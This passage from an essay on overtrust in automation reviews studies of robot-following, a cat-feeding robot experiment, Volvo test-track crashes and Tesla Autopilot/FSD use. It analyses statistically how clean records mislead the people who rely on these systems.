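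That would also fit the evacuation, where a sign on the robot stated its purpose. Participants had known the robot for only a few minutes, and it had performed badly for half of them, so a felt relationship is a poor explanation of why they followed it. Their deference would be useful if the robot were reliable. Wagner wants evacuation robots to appear authoritative because people are often slow to leave, and he notes that some were still at their desks six hours into the 1993 evacuation of the World Trade Center. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson, citing the risk that people will follow a faulty robot as one reason to build robots that simply keep out of the way.

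### Checking on the cat

People can also yield control gradually, by checking a robot a little less each week. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, asked 110 people, mainly students, to imagine going on a 28-day safari while a robot fed their cat. Each day they could either take a jungle trip or drive to another village, where they could check whether the robot had fed the cat and phone for help if it hadn't. The jungle trip came with pictures and interesting facts, and the drive with a tedious video. The cat could survive two and a half days without food.

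The robot worked without fault for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 before the trip and after each week.

| | Average trust | Checks that week |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | 5.0 | – |
| Week 1 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Week 2 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| Week 3 | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| Week 4, with the failures | 3.4 | 2.6 |

By the end, 64 of the 110 imaginary cats had died. Checking every other day, or 3.5 times a week, would have saved all of them, and people checked at close to that rate in the first week. People probably differed widely in how often they checked. If everyone had checked on a random third of days, about the average rate in week three, about 44% would have missed both of the first two failures. The actual death rate was 58%, which suggests that some people had almost stopped checking.

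The drive really was boring, but the cat was imaginary, so people with a living pet would probably check more often. (Participants who owned pets lost slightly fewer cats, but the difference was not significant.) The robot also worked faultlessly for the same three weeks for every participant. Without a comparison group whose robot sometimes failed, the experiment can't show whether participants checked less because they trusted the robot more or because they grew tired of the video. Weariness alone would not explain why reported trust rose, though people who wanted to go to the jungle may have talked themselves into trusting the robot. Ullrich and colleagues discuss this kind of wishful thinking.

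### Why warnings wore off

Before the trip, each participant watched a clip of the robot preparing food either well or badly, and read reviews from either enthusiastic or disappointed customers. At first, trust averaged 6.5 among those who saw a success and 3.5 among those who saw a failure. After a week of use the gap had shrunk to 0.8 points, and the clip had no significant effect on how often people checked the robot or how many cats died.

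Reviews mattered even less. People who had read good reviews initially trusted the robot only 0.6 points more than those who had read bad ones, and that difference disappeared within a week. After the breakdown, those who had read good reviews trusted it less (2.98 against 3.87), perhaps because they felt let down.

One bad clip is a single observation, so it makes sense for it to lose influence after a participant has made a few successful checks. Ignoring reviews makes less sense, because a rare fault is easier to find in many people's records than in one's own. Suppose a feeding robot has a 1 in 500 chance of breaking down on any day. Out of 1,000 owners, about 959 would see no breakdown in the first three weeks, yet roughly half of all the owners would have one within a year. The 41 or so owners with early breakdowns could warn any others who pay attention to reviews.

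### What three faultless weeks can establish

Statisticians can put a limit on how much a clean record proves. If a robot fails with probability *p* each day, and the days are independent, the chance of *n* faultless days in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true failure rate were higher than this bound, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. After 7 days it is about 35%. After 21 days, 0.05^(1/21) is 0.867, so the bound is about 13%, close to the 14% given by 3/21. A robot that fails once a week on average (14%) would be just outside the bound, but one that fails once every eight days would still be compatible with three weeks without a failure.

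The participants had less evidence than that, because they saw feeding results only when they checked. On average, they checked about eight times in the first three weeks. If each check showed only that day's feeding, the bound was still 31%. So checking less also gives people fewer chances to learn that the robot is unreliable, and they may mistake the lack of bad news for a good record.

In the evacuation, all 13 people who had seen the robot take the roundabout route followed it. By the same formula, that result is still compatible with a refusal rate of up to 21% among people in general.

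A person who has seen no failures is still right to grow more confident, because each day without one makes a high failure rate less plausible. Whether she can stop checking depends on how bad a failure would be. Suppose that losing the cat would be 100 times as bad as missing a jungle trip, and that the cat would die if the robot had broken down and she skipped today's check. Skipping the check is then worthwhile only if the chance of a breakdown is below 1%. She would need 299 days without a failure to bring the upper bound on that chance below 1%. After 21 days, even if she is right that the robot will probably work tomorrow, the risk may still be too high for her to go to the jungle.

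The calculation also assumes that each day resembles the last, which favors the robot. A jammed part stays jammed, and the simulated failures came three in a row. A clean record under easy conditions is also weak evidence of how a robot will perform under harder ones, and the same applies to a Tesla that has made no errors so far.

Ullrich and colleagues suggest that participants neglected the reviews because they may have treated the robot as if it had a personal relationship with them and would be more reliable for them than for other customers. People judge a friend in a similar way, by their own dealings with him, whatever others say. The researchers did not measure any such feeling, and participants knew the robot only through a clip, some reviews and the results of their checks, which gave them little reason to feel attached to it. A general habit of trusting what they saw for themselves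 would produce the same figures. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by showing some participants the daily record of a stranger's robot and asking them to decide when the stranger should check it. If their trust rose as fast and their checks fell as far, a relationship would not be needed to explain the results.

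## A test-track study of drivers who watched the road and still crashed

On a test track near Gothenburg, some drivers let their car run into an obstacle while looking straight at it, unlike the people in Ullrich and colleagues' experiment, who lost their imaginary cats because they checked on the robot too rarely. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three experiments with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. In the two experiments where the driver had to act to avoid a collision, 21 of 76 people (28%) crashed.

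### Half an hour without a mistake

All three experiments followed the same plan. The participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 whose experimental software steered and kept its distance from a robot-controlled lead car almost perfectly. The cars drove at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic. Two test leaders rode along, one as a backup driver. After 30 minutes, the cars came to an obstacle in the lane, either a full garbage bag or an inflatable car. Drivers could glimpse it 11 to 14 seconds before they would reach it, but then the lead car hid it again. The lead car swerved around the obstacle when it was about 60 metres, or three seconds, ahead of the participant's car.

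In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 drivers that they would ride in a self-driving car designed to manage the whole route. They asked the drivers to supervise it anyway, with their hands off the wheel. The drivers received no reminders to supervise, and 11 looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car then braked by itself, and only one driver had started steering before it did. These drivers were badly inattentive, but given what the researchers had told them, it was reasonable for them to expect the car to stop.

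In the other two experiments, the car did not brake for the obstacle. The 16 drivers in the second experiment had read a two-page manual saying that the car had limitations and that they must supervise it continuously, as in normal driving. If they looked away for more than 3.4 seconds, a researcher watching their faces on video triggered a message on the dashboard. The 60 drivers in the third had half an hour of training, usually in a classroom some days earlier. They were told outright that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they had to brake or steer around them. Half also got a reminder whenever they took their hands off the wheel for more than five seconds.

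| Experiment | Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief instructions | None | Inflatable car | None (the car braked) |
| 2 | Two-page manual | Eyes | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 |
| 3 | Training | Eyes | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
| 3 | Training | Eyes | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| 3 | Training | Eyes and hands | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |
| 3 | Training | Eyes and hands | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |

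The crash rates in these groups did not differ significantly. The overall rate was 28%, but with 76 drivers, the rate among similar drivers could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, distinguish a silent failure, where the system stops working as intended, from a limitation that the driver has been told about. The car hit the bag because of a limitation, not a malfunction, and the drivers in the third experiment had been given a lesson on that limitation.

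Fifteen minutes before the bag appeared, drivers in the second experiment had also seen the car make a mistake. It drifted slowly into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers did not steer it back. For those six, the car returned to its lane by itself after 8 to 18 seconds, which may have wrongly taught them that it could recover from mistakes without help.

### What the crashers saw and what they expected

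The reminders did keep drivers' eyes on the road. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the obstacle, drivers in the second and third experiments spent 93% of the time looking ahead, compared with 76% in the first. Pipkorn and colleagues re-examined the videos of all 76 drivers and found that only one looked away in the last two seconds.

Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed the obstacle before the lead car swerved, although their eyes were on the road ahead when it first came into view. The drivers who crashed had also been less attentive than the others. In the third experiment, 38% of those who crashed glanced away at some point in the final five seconds, against 7% of those who did not. So the phrase "eyes on threat" in the paper's subtitle is accurate for the last moments but slightly overstates how attentive these drivers were.

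Victor and colleagues argue that the main problem was what the drivers expected, and the interviews support this. According to a related analysis by Gustavsson and colleagues (2018), 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, despite having been told otherwise. One driver had been about to steer around the bag but held back, thinking the car would do it. Others realised too late that they had to step in. When the researchers asked the drivers why they had trusted the car so much, several pointed to how well it had driven, and one said it had made no errors until then.

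The car had no name or character, and the drivers had only half an hour to form a bond with it. Its faultless record and their wrong idea of what it could detect are enough to explain what they said. Many may also have started with some goodwill towards the car, since they worked for the company that made it.

After the drive, participants rated how far they had trusted the car to handle the situation, from 1 to 7. The crashers averaged 6.2 and the others 3.8. When Pipkorn and colleagues divided the drivers by their answers, 21 of the 46 with high trust had crashed, and none of the 26 with low trust. (By the formula for faultless records used earlier for the feeding robot, zero crashes among 26 people is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%.)

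These ratings are weaker evidence than they look because drivers gave them after the event. Someone who has just grabbed the wheel has an obvious reason to report that she didn't trust the car, and a driver who has just hit a bag may be more comfortable saying "I trusted it" than "I was slow". Experiments that change people's trust beforehand provide better evidence. Pipkorn and colleagues cite one by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), who manipulated trust through the way they introduced the system and found more collisions when trust was high.

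### Trust or slow recognition

A driver who is slow to understand what she sees will also steer late, whatever she expects of the car. Knowing when each driver first showed surprise and when she first acted helps separate the two explanations. Pipkorn and colleagues coded both times from the video. They defined the first sign of surprise as a change of expression, gaze or posture that suggested the driver had recognised something unexpected.

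| Median time before reaching the obstacle | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.6 s | 7.3 s |
| Hands on the wheel (if not there already) | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
| Start of steering | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |

High-trust drivers showed surprise no later than low-trust drivers, but they typically steered 0.8 seconds later, after the car had travelled another 16 metres. One would expect this if they had noticed the obstacle and were waiting for the car to avoid it. About half of the drivers who crashed never began to steer, and none of them braked.

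The researchers also varied the type of obstacle, which gives a second check on whether slow recognition was the main cause of the crashes. In the third experiment, drivers showed signs of surprise 8.5 seconds before impact with the inflatable car and 6.5 seconds before impact with the bag. Yet 8 of 30 hit each obstacle, when earlier recognition should have led fewer to hit the car. The comparison isn't perfect, because a car is harder to steer around than a bag, but the extra two seconds did not lead to earlier steering either.

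Recognition of the hazard still seems to have played some part. Among the high-trust drivers, those who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who did not, though the difference did not meet the strict threshold Pipkorn and colleagues had set (*p* = .028, where they required .01). A trusting driver who notices the hazard early may have time to change her mind when the car does nothing.

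Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay through looming, the way an object swells in a person's view as it gets nearer. An object of width *W* at distance *d* takes up an angle of about *W*/*d*. If the car approaches at speed *v*, that angle grows at a rate of about

*Wv*/*d*²

The rate at which an obstacle appears to grow quadruples each time the distance halves, so it seems to grow slowly for a long time and then very fast. A driver who expects the car to brake will tolerate more of this growth before she feels something is wrong. At a constant speed, the obstacle was growing about three times as fast when the typical high-trust driver started steering as when the typical low-trust driver did, because (1.9/1.1)² is about 3.

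Independent research supports this account. A report by the transport research centre Safe-D (2021) found that models based on looming predicted drivers' responses better than models based on a fixed reaction time. In a simulator study that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2019) compared drivers using adaptive cruise control with drivers using ordinary cruise control, which never slows for other cars. When the car ahead braked, the adaptive system should have slowed but failed without warning, and the drivers using it braked later than those using ordinary cruise control. Neither group had been controlling the speed, so the difference was most likely due to what the drivers expected of the system.

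Even so, looming doesn't establish why drivers steered late. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that a driver who takes in the same visual evidence more slowly would also steer late. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* raises the possibility that automation delays even drivers who fully expect to act, because their gaze no longer guides their hands as it does in manual steering. The Volvo experiments also had no group driving the same route manually, so they can't show how many people would have hit the obstacle without any automation to rely on.

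### Whether hands on the wheel help

Many cars with partial automation require the driver to keep a hand on the wheel, on the assumption that a driver who is holding it can step in sooner. In the Volvo experiments, this requirement made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, 9 of the 30 drivers who got hands-on-wheel reminders crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who got only the reminders to look ahead. Seven of the nine had their hands on the wheel as they approached the obstacle. The requirement also didn't make people steer earlier.

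These groups are too small to show that holding the wheel is useless. By rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a 16-percentage-point reduction in the crash rate to a 29-point increase. *Redesigning Today’s Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in Delft that suggests holding the wheel helps. Students supervised a simulated car while doing a memory task on a laptop. Those with a hand on the wheel failed to respond to 4 of 26 hazards, compared with 12 of 26 for those with their hands off.

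Nearly all of that difference came from the first hazard, a fallen tree, which 10 of the 13 hands-off drivers ignored. At the second, a stalled motorcycle, two people in each group did nothing. The measure may also favour the hands-on group. Cabrall and colleagues looked for any steering or braking while the hazard was in view, and a hand resting on the wheel may move it slightly even when the driver isn't trying to avoid anything.

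Still, both results could be right. The Delft students were busy with another task, and holding the wheel may have kept some of them aware of the driving. The Volvo drivers were already looking ahead, and holding the wheel did not make it clear to them who was responsible for steering. The type of hazard may also matter. Pipkorn and colleagues mention a study by Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017) in which drivers corrected a drifting car more often when the system required those who ignored its visual reminders to put their hands on the wheel.

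### Beyond the Volvo track

The Volvo experiments could have made drivers more passive than they would be on a real road. Drivers knew they were in a study, with a test leader in the car and a bag or a balloon in front of them. Some said afterwards that hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous, and two of the five who crashed in the second experiment had chosen not to intervene. If they felt safe, the trust they reported is not quite trust in Lee and See's sense. The car also drove unusually well. A system that wandered in its lane would have given drivers more to correct and less reason for confidence.

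In the Virginia study *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021), 96 members of the public drove a modified Infiniti for 36 miles on public roads and then on a test track, where they sometimes texted or watched videos. On the track, either a safety driver in the back seat used a concealed second steering wheel to steer the car out of its lane, or the vehicle in front swerved to reveal a much slower vehicle. Thirteen people had still not reacted when the staff intervened after six seconds.

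Several drivers who met the slow vehicle were looking ahead but did not brake because, they explained, they wanted to "see what the car would do". Waiting was less of a mistake here than on the Volvo track, because the Infiniti's adaptive cruise control could slow down for the vehicle, and for some drivers it did. But the attitude is the same, and a driver who waits loses some of the time she needs to act. After the surprise, the drivers looked at the road slightly more and were more likely to hold the wheel, but their ratings of trust in the steering system did not change significantly.

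Russell and colleagues staged their emergencies on a test track, so even this study does not show how often attentive drivers fail to act in ordinary traffic. Recent simulator work has concentrated on failures without a warning. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which such failures led to slower responses and late braking. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the car steers towards a motorcycle on every automated drive, and the researchers warn participants beforehand that the automation may cause a collision. That design can test how well people step in when they expect trouble, but it cannot reproduce the situation of the Volvo drivers, who had reason to expect none after half an hour of good driving.

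### Knowing whose turn it is

A driver had about three seconds after the lead car swerved to notice the obstacle, understand that the Volvo would not avoid it, and start steering. A reminder to look ahead helps drivers notice the obstacle. Victor and colleagues compare the rest of the problem to two players who let a ball drop between them because each leaves it to the other. This can happen even when both players are watching the ball.

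This is a problem for cars that use a cabin camera to check whether the driver is paying attention, because the camera can track her eyes but not what she expects the car to do. Her behaviour may give indirect signs of those expectations. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, analysed how 54 of the Volvo drivers behaved over the whole drive and found three patterns associated with crashing: looking at the road too little, staring fixedly at its centre, and responding slowly to reminders. An algorithm that combined them identified the crashers very well, but it still needs to be validated on drivers other than those used to develop it. The fixed stare is the most interesting pattern because a simple attention monitor would count it as paying attention.

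The car can also make clear who should act by asking the driver to take over. Pipkorn (2020), in *The automation effect*, describes another test-track experiment, in which drivers did not have to supervise the car and it asked them to take over shortly before a hazard came into view. All of them took over and none crashed, and they handled the hazard much as they did after driving manually. They also had more warning than the drivers behind the swerving lead car, so the request was not their only advantage. A car can make such a request only if it detects that it is about to need help, and the XC90 had not detected the bag.

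## Tesla Autopilot and Full Self-Driving: long experience, a suggestive name and fatal crashes

Many Tesla owners have had years of good driving from their cars' systems, compared with half an hour for the drivers on the Volvo track. The systems are also called Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, and some owners are devoted to the company. Long experience, the names and devotion to the company could each make a driver too confident to keep watching the road. Because these factors usually occur together, the most useful evidence comes from cases where one changes and the others stay much the same.

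### What the systems do and how Tesla checks the driver

Autopilot, which Tesla released in October 2015 and designed for highways, keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also works on ordinary streets, where it follows a navigation route, changes lanes and turns at junctions. Tesla began giving selected owners a test version, FSD Beta, in October 2020, and now sells the product as Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

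Autopilot and Full Self-Driving are both Level 2 systems, so the driver must supervise them constantly. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes everyday use that has moved far from constant supervision. The 95% figure is the estimate of an Uber driver in San Francisco, who lets the car handle city streets, hills and parking.

Tesla originally checked drivers' attention with a sensor that measured torque, the slight twisting force of a hand on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none, the car issued escalating warnings. From 2021, some models also used a cabin camera. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US cars for a software update with stronger alerts, after federal regulators questioned whether its checks prevented misuse.

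Reports differ on how Tesla currently checks that drivers are paying attention. According to TechSpot, Tesla now relies on the camera to judge whether the driver is watching the road. Fadilpasic (2026), in *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*, writes that the car still requires torque on the wheel. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, lists eye movements, head movements and steering input. The reports may describe different software versions. Fadilpasic and Popa agree that owners can fool the checks, and the methods they mention include sunglasses, paper over the lens, doll heads and photographs of the owner.

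Tesla may be adding a further check. Jadhav (2026), in *Tesla app code shows cabin camera identity check for FSD*, reports that the system could refuse to engage unless the driver matches an approved profile. This would keep out unauthorised drivers, but it would not show whether an authorised driver was paying attention.

The preparation drivers need before using FSD differs between countries. The Dutch regulator approved FSD in April 2026, and drivers there must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch it on. Five other EU countries have accepted the Dutch certificate. One owner told researchers in 2024 that anyone in the United States could try the system for $99 a month.

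### Relaxing with Autopilot, gripping the wheel with FSD Beta

For several years, many Tesla owners had both Autopilot, which rarely surprised them, and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, which often did. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 users in the first half of 2022. These users had driven with Autopilot for an average of 27 months. About four in five also had FSD Beta, which they had used for an average of eight months. The researchers asked mostly open questions and counted how many people raised each theme. A dash in the table means the paper gives no count.

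| What drivers described | Autopilot | FSD Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Less effort than driving by hand | 73 | – |
| More effort than driving by hand | – | 25 |
| Less stress | 33 | – |
| More stress | – | 19 |
| Taking their eyes off the road | 46 | – |
| Use on roads the system was not designed for | 48 | – |
| Hands off the wheel for longer than the system allows | 21 | 2 |
| Letting the mind wander, or dozing | 15 | – |

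One driver said of using Autopilot, "I have gone 44 miles without looking up." Others hung weights on the steering wheel to imitate a hand, including a tungsten bar and a purse containing 150 pennies. A driver who had nodded off several times explained that the car did not detect it because a sleeping person's hands can still rest on the wheel.

FSD Beta made people tense. One driver intervened 43 times on an 11-mile round trip. Another gave Autopilot about 80% of normal attention and FSD Beta "200%". Many interviewees used both systems, so personality differences can't easily explain the contrast. Nor can a suggestive name, since drivers gave more attention to the system with the bolder name.

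Tesla had also emailed its beta testers to tell them to keep their hands on the wheel, warning that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". The warning may have made them more vigilant, although a driver who has to intervene four times a mile would probably stay alert without it. Tesla had chosen many of the testers for their careful driving, and the researchers recruited them through online Tesla communities, so the counts do not show how common any of this was among ordinary owners. The researchers also counted a theme only when a participant mentioned it.

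Autopilot users reacted differently to mistakes. One driver who had been too trusting hit some road debris, got scared and started paying attention again. Another was talking to a passenger on a familiar road when the car ran over a large block of Styrofoam, but still reported trusting Autopilot more than FSD Beta and being less ready to take over when using Autopilot.

FSD has improved a great deal since then, and some drivers now sleep while using it. Popa describes an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or otherwise distracted, 17 of them posted in 2026, and 13 police citations in California. An owner who sleeps while the system drives told NBC, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." Fadilpasic writes that police in Ottawa stopped a driver in November 2026 whose eyes were closed and hands were off the wheel, and that the penalty was C$490.

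A few dozen videos can't show what share of owners sleep at the wheel. But if drivers are watching less than the beta testers did, the system's improved record explains it better than the name does, because Tesla kept the name and even added "Supervised" to it while the number of errors fell. The owner who spoke to NBC also cited the improved record.

The videos prompted Raja Krishnamoorthi, a US congressman, to ask federal officials whether Tesla's monitoring works. He also objected to a message that encourages drivers to "stay focused with FSD" when the car detects that they are drowsy. Drivers have to supervise FSD, and a drowsy driver may be unfit to do so. One of Nordhoff's interviewees, who felt safer with Autopilot as a backup against dozing off late at night, would probably have welcomed the message. Autopilot could indeed make drowsy drivers safer if they would have kept driving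 anyway, but not if they would otherwise have pulled over.

### A toddler, a second driver, a better driver

Nordhoff's interviewees often compared FSD Beta to a person, usually an incompetent one. They called it a "drunk toddler" and a teenage student driver, and spoke of "babysitting" it. The driver who had gone 44 miles on Autopilot without looking up compared FSD to a five-year-old learning to drive. So the system they described in the most human terms was also the one they watched most closely.

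This fits the finding by Waytz and colleagues that people look for a mind in things that behave unpredictably. The errors probably caused both the metaphors and the vigilance. The kind of mind also matters, because nobody would trust a toddler to drive. Iris's drivers, by contrast, had heard a calm voice that seemed to know what was coming.

*Elon Musk's Appetite for Destruction* (The New York Times, 2023) profiles an owner who shows the same pattern. David Alford, a software engineer in Fresno, said his car could be "moody" in bright sun and that in fog "it freaks out". He used FSD for 90% of his driving, but he held his foot over the brake near a crosswalk and never tired of studying what the car did.

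By 2024 some drivers were describing FSD as a better driver than themselves. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera interviewed 17 FSD users between March and July 2024 for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Fifteen reported using it at least 90% of the time. One said, "It drives better than a human," and another believed it had saved them by swerving away from a car that ran a red light. Others still talked of babysitting it, and a military officer who had monitored aircraft systems reported always looking for a mistake.

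Drivers' descriptions did not consistently match how well they monitored the car. One who considered FSD a much better driver also said that trust had to start again after every software update. Another explained that supervising means watching both the traffic and the car, like having "almost 2 sets of drivers", but admitted falling asleep for a few seconds on the highway. With 17 people and no recordings of where they looked, the study can't rule out a weaker link between praise and inattention.

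The interviews show why staying alert is hard. One driver said that at intersections he knew well, the car did the same thing 98 times out of 100 and then, without warning, did something different. If the deviations are independent, a driver who crosses such an intersection once a day has a 55% chance of seeing none in 30 days (0.98^30). After a month without one, she could easily conclude that the car handled the intersection reliably.

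The closest thing in these accounts to a relationship that drivers feel is loyalty to Tesla. In 2018 Dave Key was using Autopilot on a road he had driven many times when he turned to look at a favourite mountain-bike trail, and his car hit a parked police SUV. He told The New York Times that he had felt a "false sense of security". He later bought three more Teslas. During a drive with the reporter, FSD stopped halfway across a road with traffic approaching, and Key said the problem was that he had not yet received a software update.

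Lee and See would expect trust in someone's motives to survive failures in this way. But Key's loyalty was to a company and its goal of preventing road deaths, rather than to the car, which he replaced several times. That loyalty clearly affected what he bought and how he explained mistakes. There is less evidence that it made him passive, because he took over within a second or two when the car stopped in the road. A familiar route and a car that usually stayed in its lane are enough to explain his inattention in 2018.

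### Regular users of three makers' systems

Comparing Tesla with other carmakers helps show how much of this is peculiar to Tesla. For *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (2023), Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed about 200 regular users of each of three systems in 2021: Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Two of the researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads, but they must still watch the road.

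| Share of users | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Text at least sometimes with the system on | 49% | 44% | 19% |
| Text at least sometimes with the system off | 14% | 18% | 10% |
| Look away for more than a few seconds with the system on | 54% | 44% | 22% |
| Look away for more than a few seconds with the system off | 12% | 19% | 10% |
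| Have had to step in suddenly after unexpected behaviour | 25% | 48% | 23% |

Super Cruise users were more trusting than Tesla drivers. More than half were comfortable not watching, although the system's name suggests little more than good cruise control. Its hands-free design may make it seem more capable, and IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) notes that Super Cruise's television commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song.

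Autopilot users had needed to step in suddenly about twice as often as the others, yet 42% were comfortable leaving the car unwatched. Their comfort depended somewhat on the situation. Of that 42%, 75% were comfortable doing so on free-flowing highways and 32% in heavy stop-and-go traffic. But 43% were also comfortable doing so on slow local roads, which the Autopilot of 2021 was not designed for.

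Reminders to pay attention helped some people. Among Autopilot users who had been doing something else when a reminder came, 36% said they did this less often afterwards, but 19% said they did it more often. The second group may have come to rely on the reminder to tell them when to look up.

Mueller and colleagues stress that they can't separate the effects of the systems from differences between their owners. Super Cruise owners tended to be older and Tesla owners younger, and both groups had a larger share of men than the Nissan group. Some answers are also doubtful. For example, 6% of Autopilot users said they at least sometimes slept while driving with the system off, which suggests that a few answered carelessly or jokingly, so the 10% who reported sleeping with it on may be too high.

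Following the same drivers over time avoids comparing different owners. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier trial in which volunteers drove a Volvo for four weeks, so neither Tesla's name nor its following was involved. Later in the trial, they were more likely to take their eyes or hands off the driving when they used the car's lane-centring system than when they drove manually.

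### A trained driver's crash

Raffi Krikorian used to run Uber's self-driving division, where his team trained drivers to take over from automated cars. In 2026 he published an account of wrecking his own Tesla Model X with FSD on and his children in the back (Electrek, *Former Uber self-driving chief crashes his Tesla on FSD, exposes supervision problem*).

At first he used FSD only on highways, where the lanes are clear and traffic is predictable. After a trial on a local road went well, he came to use it there routinely. By the day of the crash, he had had three years of flawless driving with it and was on a residential route he had driven hundreds of times. As the car entered a turn, the steering wheel jerked one way and then the other, and the car slowed unexpectedly. His hands were already on the wheel. He turned it to take over, and the car hit a concrete wall. He suffered a concussion,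 and the children were unharmed.

He knew that such systems can fail, so general ignorance of their limits can't explain the crash. He attributes it to the car's good driving, which had taught him to monitor instead of steer. He writes that drivers need five to eight seconds to re-engage mentally after automation hands back control. At 40 km/h, a car covers 56 to 89 metres in that time, enough to take it through most residential turns.

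His record with the car was also weaker evidence of its reliability than it felt. By the formula for faultless records, even 300 trips without a failure on one route are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 100 trips.

Krikorian's memory of the crash is hazy, and part of his account comes from one of his sons. He says he does not know enough to blame Tesla's technology, and his own sudden steering may have contributed. One crash can't support Electrek's conclusion that if an expert can be caught like this, the average owner "doesn't stand a chance", because experts who take over successfully rarely write about it. Nothing in the story suggests that he felt affection for the car or sensed that it had a mind.

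### What the names suggest

In a study IIHS published in 2019, described in InsideEVs' *IIHS: Consumers Can Overestimate Driver-Assist Like Tesla's Autopilot*, about 2,000 people heard the names of partial automation systems and said which activities would be safe while using them. For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names.

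Autopilot was already famous, so people may have been responding to Tesla's reputation as well as the name. An experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety avoided this problem by presenting one system under two invented names, AutonoDrive and DriveAssist. People expected more of AutonoDrive. But the AutonoDrive briefing stressed the system's abilities, while the DriveAssist briefing stressed its limits, so the name alone may have had little effect.

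Tesla's owners had also heard claims about what the system could do. According to The New York Times, Elon Musk, the chief executive, chose the name "Autopilot" over "Copilot" and said in January 2016 that the system was "probably better" than a human driver. That November, Tesla released a video with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving. I had Autopilot on'* suggests that a motorist whom police stopped for speeding in Colorado took such claims literally, though the motorist may have blamed the car to avoid a ticket.

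Regulators have acted against the names. California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers, and in December 2025 an administrative judge found that the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" was "unambiguously false". The department gave Tesla time to change its marketing or face suspension of its licence to sell cars. In February 2026 it announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state, and it did not suspend the licence. In April 2025, a few weeks after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car alarmed the public, China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance.

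New names may correct prospective buyers' expectations, but they are less likely to change the mind of someone who has watched the car drive itself to work for three years.

### Three fatal crashes

The first fatal crash with Autopilot on happened in Florida in May 2016, according to IIHS's *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation*. Joshua Brown's Model S hit a tractor-trailer that was turning across a highway near Williston, and neither he nor the car braked. Federal investigators found that he had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip and that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

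Brown had nicknamed the car Tessy, and a month before the crash he posted a video crediting it with saving him from a collision with a truck. Of the drivers in these three crashes, he shows the clearest sign of fondness for his car. But he was also an enthusiast who had tested its abilities over many miles and believed it had prevented a crash, which would be reason enough for confidence even without fondness.

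Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in Mountain View, California, in March 2018, when his Model X steered into a damaged highway barrier. Electrek notes that he did not touch the wheel in the six seconds before the impact. Investigators found that a game had been running on his phone. He had also told people close to him that Autopilot had steered towards the same spot on earlier trips. If so, he knew about the fault but still did not watch the road there that morning. Mukherjee and colleagues write that investigators blamed both his overreliance on the system and its design.

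In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. He testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake.

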